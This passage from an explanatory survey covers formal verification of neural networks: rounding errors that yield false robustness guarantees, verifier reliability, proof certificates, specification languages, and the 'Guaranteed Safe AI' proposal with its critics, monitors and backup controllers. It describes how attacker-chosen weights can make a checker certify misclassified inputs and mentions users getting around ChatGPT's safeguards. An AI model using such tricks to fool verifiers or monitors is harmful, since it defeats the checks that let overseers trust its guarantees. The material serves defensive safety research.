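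Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a function on real numbers, from practical soundness, which concerns the program that runs. Bound propagation can be practically sound if the deployed program always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier uses that order with the same precision and rounding. If the order can vary, Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that follows only one order may miss some outputs.

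These attacks require control over the weights. Murray (2026) examined how much rounding matters without an attacker in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. Murray tested a formally verified robustness checker, based on Lipschitz constants, that avoids rounding in its own arithmetic by using exact fractions. The checker still issued false guarantees, but for three ordinary networks, Murray found them only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search of the certified test images found none at the distances people normally test.

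Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelled the addition in the next layer. With real numbers, this makes almost no difference, but 32-bit arithmetic loses small digits, as in the example above. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the checker still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the guaranteed distance that the network classified differently. The same change produced 370 false guarantees on CIFAR-10, 7.9% of the guarantees issued.

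A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray instead calculates a separate bound on the rounding error and requires a correspondingly larger margin between the top two scores. The new check takes milliseconds per image and rejects all the false guarantees that Murray found. It certifies almost as many images as before on every dataset except CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recover most of the lost certifications.

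Rounding is less of a problem for some module types. A hardened logic gate network contains only zeros and ones, so there is nothing to round. Rounding never makes the smaller of two numbers the larger, so a ReLU module with non-negative weights stays monotone if the computer always adds in the same order.

A function that is monotone on the real numbers may not be monotone once a computer rounds the results. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), always increases on the real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. Because of this small drop, a proof of monotonicity over the real numbers does not hold for the program that runs.

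### Verifying the code itself

Verifiers usually analyse an exported copy of a network rather than the original program. *TorchLean* (2026) warns that some export tools record only the operations from one run. Suppose a brake module doubles its safety distance on wet roads, but an engineer exports it using a dry-road example. The copy may lack the wet-road rule, so a proof about the copy would not cover wet roads.

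One way to avoid this problem is to verify the code. Software verifiers can analyse C programs, including their rounding. Manino and colleagues tested the 2024 versions of eight such tools on 912 small programs, which ranged from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 15 minutes of computing time per program.

On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11% of the programs, the wrong answer for 3%, and no answer for the rest, so more than a fifth of their answers were wrong. Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were false alarms and 10 declared an unsafe program safe. The most reliable tool, ESBMC, gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones.

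The average tool solved 42% of the problems on single layers but at most 10% in any category of complete networks. It solved 3% of those on a set of controllers with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. The 2025 version of ESBMC gave 231 correct answers and ten wrong ones, while the 2026 version gave no wrong answers but only 114 correct ones. For most modules, it is currently more practical to combine an ordinary verifier with a separate bound on rounding errors, as Murray does.

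### Checking the verifier

If a verifier reports a counterexample, anyone can run the network on it and see whether the output violates the specification. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check. Some verifiers therefore produce a proof certificate, a record of the steps in the proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

For the two-neuron module from the section on verification, the certificate could list the three final cases and the reason y is at most 2 in each. The checker confirms that these cases cover every possibility and that each inequality is correct. This check does not depend on how the verifier chose the cases, so bugs in the complicated code that makes those choices would not cause anyone to accept a false proof.

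*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes the drawbacks of producing proofs with the verifier Marabou. Marabou records its cases as a tree, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and take a lot of memory to store. It also has to turn off some of its optimisations. The paper proposes merging similar neurons into a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. The certificate then has two parts, one showing that the smaller network is safe and the other that the merging was valid. The paper does not measure how much this saves.

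A checker can also have bugs, but it is usually small enough to verify. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) cites a checker for Marabou's certificates that other researchers proved correct in the theorem prover Imandra. Davis and colleagues instead verified part of their own verifier, VERAPAK, so that their proof covers every run in advance.

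VERAPAK divides a region of inputs into boxes and sends each box to another verifier. If that verifier cannot decide whether a box is safe, VERAPAK divides the box again. For example, it might divide a 10 by 8 rectangle into 16 boxes, each 2.5 by 2. If a bug left out one of these boxes, VERAPAK could declare the rectangle safe without checking all of it.

Davis and colleagues used the language Dafny to prove that the boxes fill the whole region without overlapping and that the process stops. It stops because a computer can divide a number only a limited number of times. If an input's range has width 1 and each cut halves it, the limit is 149 cuts. With five inputs, VERAPAK could make up to 745 cuts in a row, and each could double the number of boxes. The proof therefore rules out an endless loop, but the process could still take too long to be practical.

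The proof treats the boundaries of the boxes as real numbers, and it assumes that a sorting function from the Python library NumPy works correctly and that the other verifiers are sound. It also concerns a model of VERAPAK written in Dafny, while the tool itself is written in Python. Davis and colleagues tested the Python code on 100,000 generated regions and found no violations, but the tests allowed for small rounding errors, so they could have missed a very thin gap between two boxes.

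### Asking the verifier the right question

A correct verifier can still check a different property from the one the engineer intended. The first version of the specification language VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and verifiers used incompatible variants of it. Engineers also could not specify whether they wanted a proof about real or floating-point numbers.

Roy and colleagues gave version 2.0 a precise grammar and meaning, and used the theorem prover Agda to check that the definitions are consistent. Engineers must now declare a number type, such as "float32" or "real". Choosing "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding, so readers of the specification can see that the result may not hold for the program that runs.

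ONNX, the usual file format for networks in verification, has no formal definition of what its operations compute, so what a network file means can be ambiguous. A working group formed in 2024 to write a definition for part of the format, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date.

Engineers can write the wrong specification even in a precise language. Suppose an engineer wants to cover inputs between −3 and 3 but accidentally writes "x ≥ 3 and x ≤ −3". No number meets both conditions, so no counterexample can exist. The proof would be correct but worthless, because every network satisfies the specification. Asking the verifier for an example of an allowed input would reveal the mistake.

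### Requirements that nobody can write down

The specification for the car in a crosswind was a single inequality about the controller's numerical inputs and outputs. A requirement like "does not deceive the user" is very different because a list of permitted sentences cannot express it. "The shop closes at six" is honest if the speaker believes it, but deceptive if the speaker knows that the shop is closed all day.

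*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses a similar example, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person and the world. Developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to identify its beliefs. Reasonable people also disagree about borderline cases of harm.

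Developers can replace such a requirement with something easier to measure. For instance, they could require every factual claim to match an encyclopedia, but a chatbot could still mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute that works well in normal situations may fail once developers optimise a system for it. The constant modules in the previous section are a simple example, since they satisfied fairness and robustness requirements without doing anything useful.

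The large number of local robustness proofs reflects how easy the property is to write down more than how much it contributes to safety. To state it, an engineer needs only an example input, a distance and the network's own answer. Nobody has to define a dog or a stop sign, so the same formula works for any classifier. But a network that consistently mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can satisfy the property, which requires only that the answer be stable. It also covers only small changes to the input. Snow on a stop sign changes many pixels by large amounts, so the snowy image would normally be far outside the proved region.

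Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifying the whole system when its parts are hard to specify. For example, engineers can state that a car must not hit anyone, even though they cannot define exactly which images show a pedestrian. But to prove that the car meets this requirement, they also need a description of how the car and the people around it move.

### The proposal for Guaranteed Safe AI

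Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "Guaranteed Safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it does not.

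"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", whose 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argues that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence in powerful AI systems. It points out that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper would require developers of dangerous systems to show that the risk is acceptably low, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants already do.

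Under the proposal, the verifier can check each plan or design that the AI system produces before anyone uses it, without anyone having to understand the system's weights. This differs from building a network out of checkable modules, but both approaches rely on assumptions about the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

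(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose a controller acts ten times per second and the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each time. The guarantee falls to about 96% after an hour, or 36,000 steps, and to about 42% after a day. The true probability may be much higher, but a guarantee that covers a long period requires an extremely accurate model.

### Critics and a reply

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can at best cover rough approximations of the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its landing software, but this proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

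Dickson also doubts that anyone could build the necessary world models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, for example, screening DNA sequences before a machine produces them. Dickson argues that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a good model, someone would have to measure the current state of the world in enough detail to use it. A customer who receives a proof about a machine also cannot easily tell whether the proof describes the machine that was delivered.

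Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, makes some of the same points in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that large networks have far too many parameters to verify and that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people study specific threats directly.

In a published reply to both critics, one of the proposal's co-authors argues that a world model can be imprecise as long as it is cautious. For example, a model that establishes only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees is enough if the equipment is safe up to 60. Similarly, a DNA screening system could reject any virus with a protein that might help it enter human cells, without having to predict the course of an illness. This would also block some useful gene therapies.

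This is a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, but it covers only one way of causing harm. Dickson also mentioned that someone could insert a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA. A cautious model is sound only if it includes every important route to harm, and no proof can show that it does.

The reply recommends adding a monitor and a simpler backup controller in case the model is wrong, like those Zheng and colleagues propose for systems with large models. The verifier then only has to prove that the system will remain in a state from which the backup can recover, which may require looking just two steps ahead.

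According to the reply, the approach has important limits. It is unlikely to work for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended, and is better suited to power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds responded that advocates use narrow, well-understood problems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that they are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds also asked for a working demonstration.

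### Which objections apply to designed modules

The objection that neural networks are too large to verify mostly does not apply to small modules, because current verifiers can prove useful properties of networks with thousands of parameters, and sometimes millions. The objection does apply if the small module depends on signals from a large transformer that nobody has verified.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that results about real numbers are irrelevant to networks that use floating-point numbers. Murray's experiments suggest that this claim is too strong for ordinary networks, where false guarantees appeared only at very small distances. If an attacker may have chosen the weights, however, the concern is serious and engineers need a proof that accounts for rounding.

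The problem of the world model remains, but contracts between modules make it easier to manage. For example, a contract can state that a distance sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres. Engineers can test this before deployment and monitor it afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions and that writing them down is an advantage. An explicit assumption can still be false, and an unusually strong gust would invalidate the crosswind proof even if its mathematics were correct.

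A contract guarantees an output only when its assumption holds, so a monitor that detects violations of the assumption is useful even if the guarantee is real. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment on the reply, suggested that monitoring would then be pointless. Monitoring is much harder when the assumption concerns the meaning of a learned signal. To check that a detector's output means "pedestrian ahead", for example, the car would need another reliable way of detecting pedestrians. The signal could also carry extra information, as in the earlier examples of leakage.

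A digital fingerprint partly answers Dickson's objection about matching a proof to a machine, because it can show that a company deployed the same network file that the verifier examined. It cannot show that the hardware works correctly, and people who use a network over the internet still have to trust the company to run that file. The reply proposes tamper-resistant hardware to address this.

Extending these proofs from narrow examples to general AI is harder. The best proofs in the previous sections concern controllers, small classifiers and networks that process tables of data. Dividing a general system into modules would let engineers verify some of them, but they would still lack a specification for the modules that interpret language or make broad judgements. Hatfield-Dodds also expects explicitly written software to perform worse than machine learning on many tasks. Several checkable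 designs in this field lose accuracy too, so developers under competitive pressure may not use them.

### What has changed now that AI can write proofs

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that even simple guarantees about software required a lot of highly specialised work, and they hoped AI could take over much of it. The reply to the critics cited a rise in success rates on a set of mathematics competition problems, from 26% to 63% in a year.

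AI has since advanced far beyond that. In 2026, it proved major open theorems, and it also does the more routine work that verification requires. Murray developed the rounding proofs in the theorem prover Rocq with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT. Murray checked the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements, while Rocq checked the proof steps. A shortage of people who can write proofs is therefore no longer a good reason to expect formal verification to fail.

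Most of the critics' other objections were not about writing proofs. Dickson already expected AI to help write them but doubted that it would soon help enough with modelling the world. A proof about a car starts from assumptions about tyres, sensors and pedestrians rather than from axioms that mathematicians have agreed on, and only measurements can show whether those assumptions are accurate.

AI's success in mathematics does not show whether it can build good world models, but AI may help people write better specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two versions give different results. A bank, for instance, might consider two definitions of fairness. One requires the same decision for applicants who differ only in gender, and the other requires equal approval rates for men and women. If the men and women who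 apply have different incomes, a network could satisfy the first definition and violate the second. An AI system could find such cases quickly, but the bank would still have to decide which definition to use.
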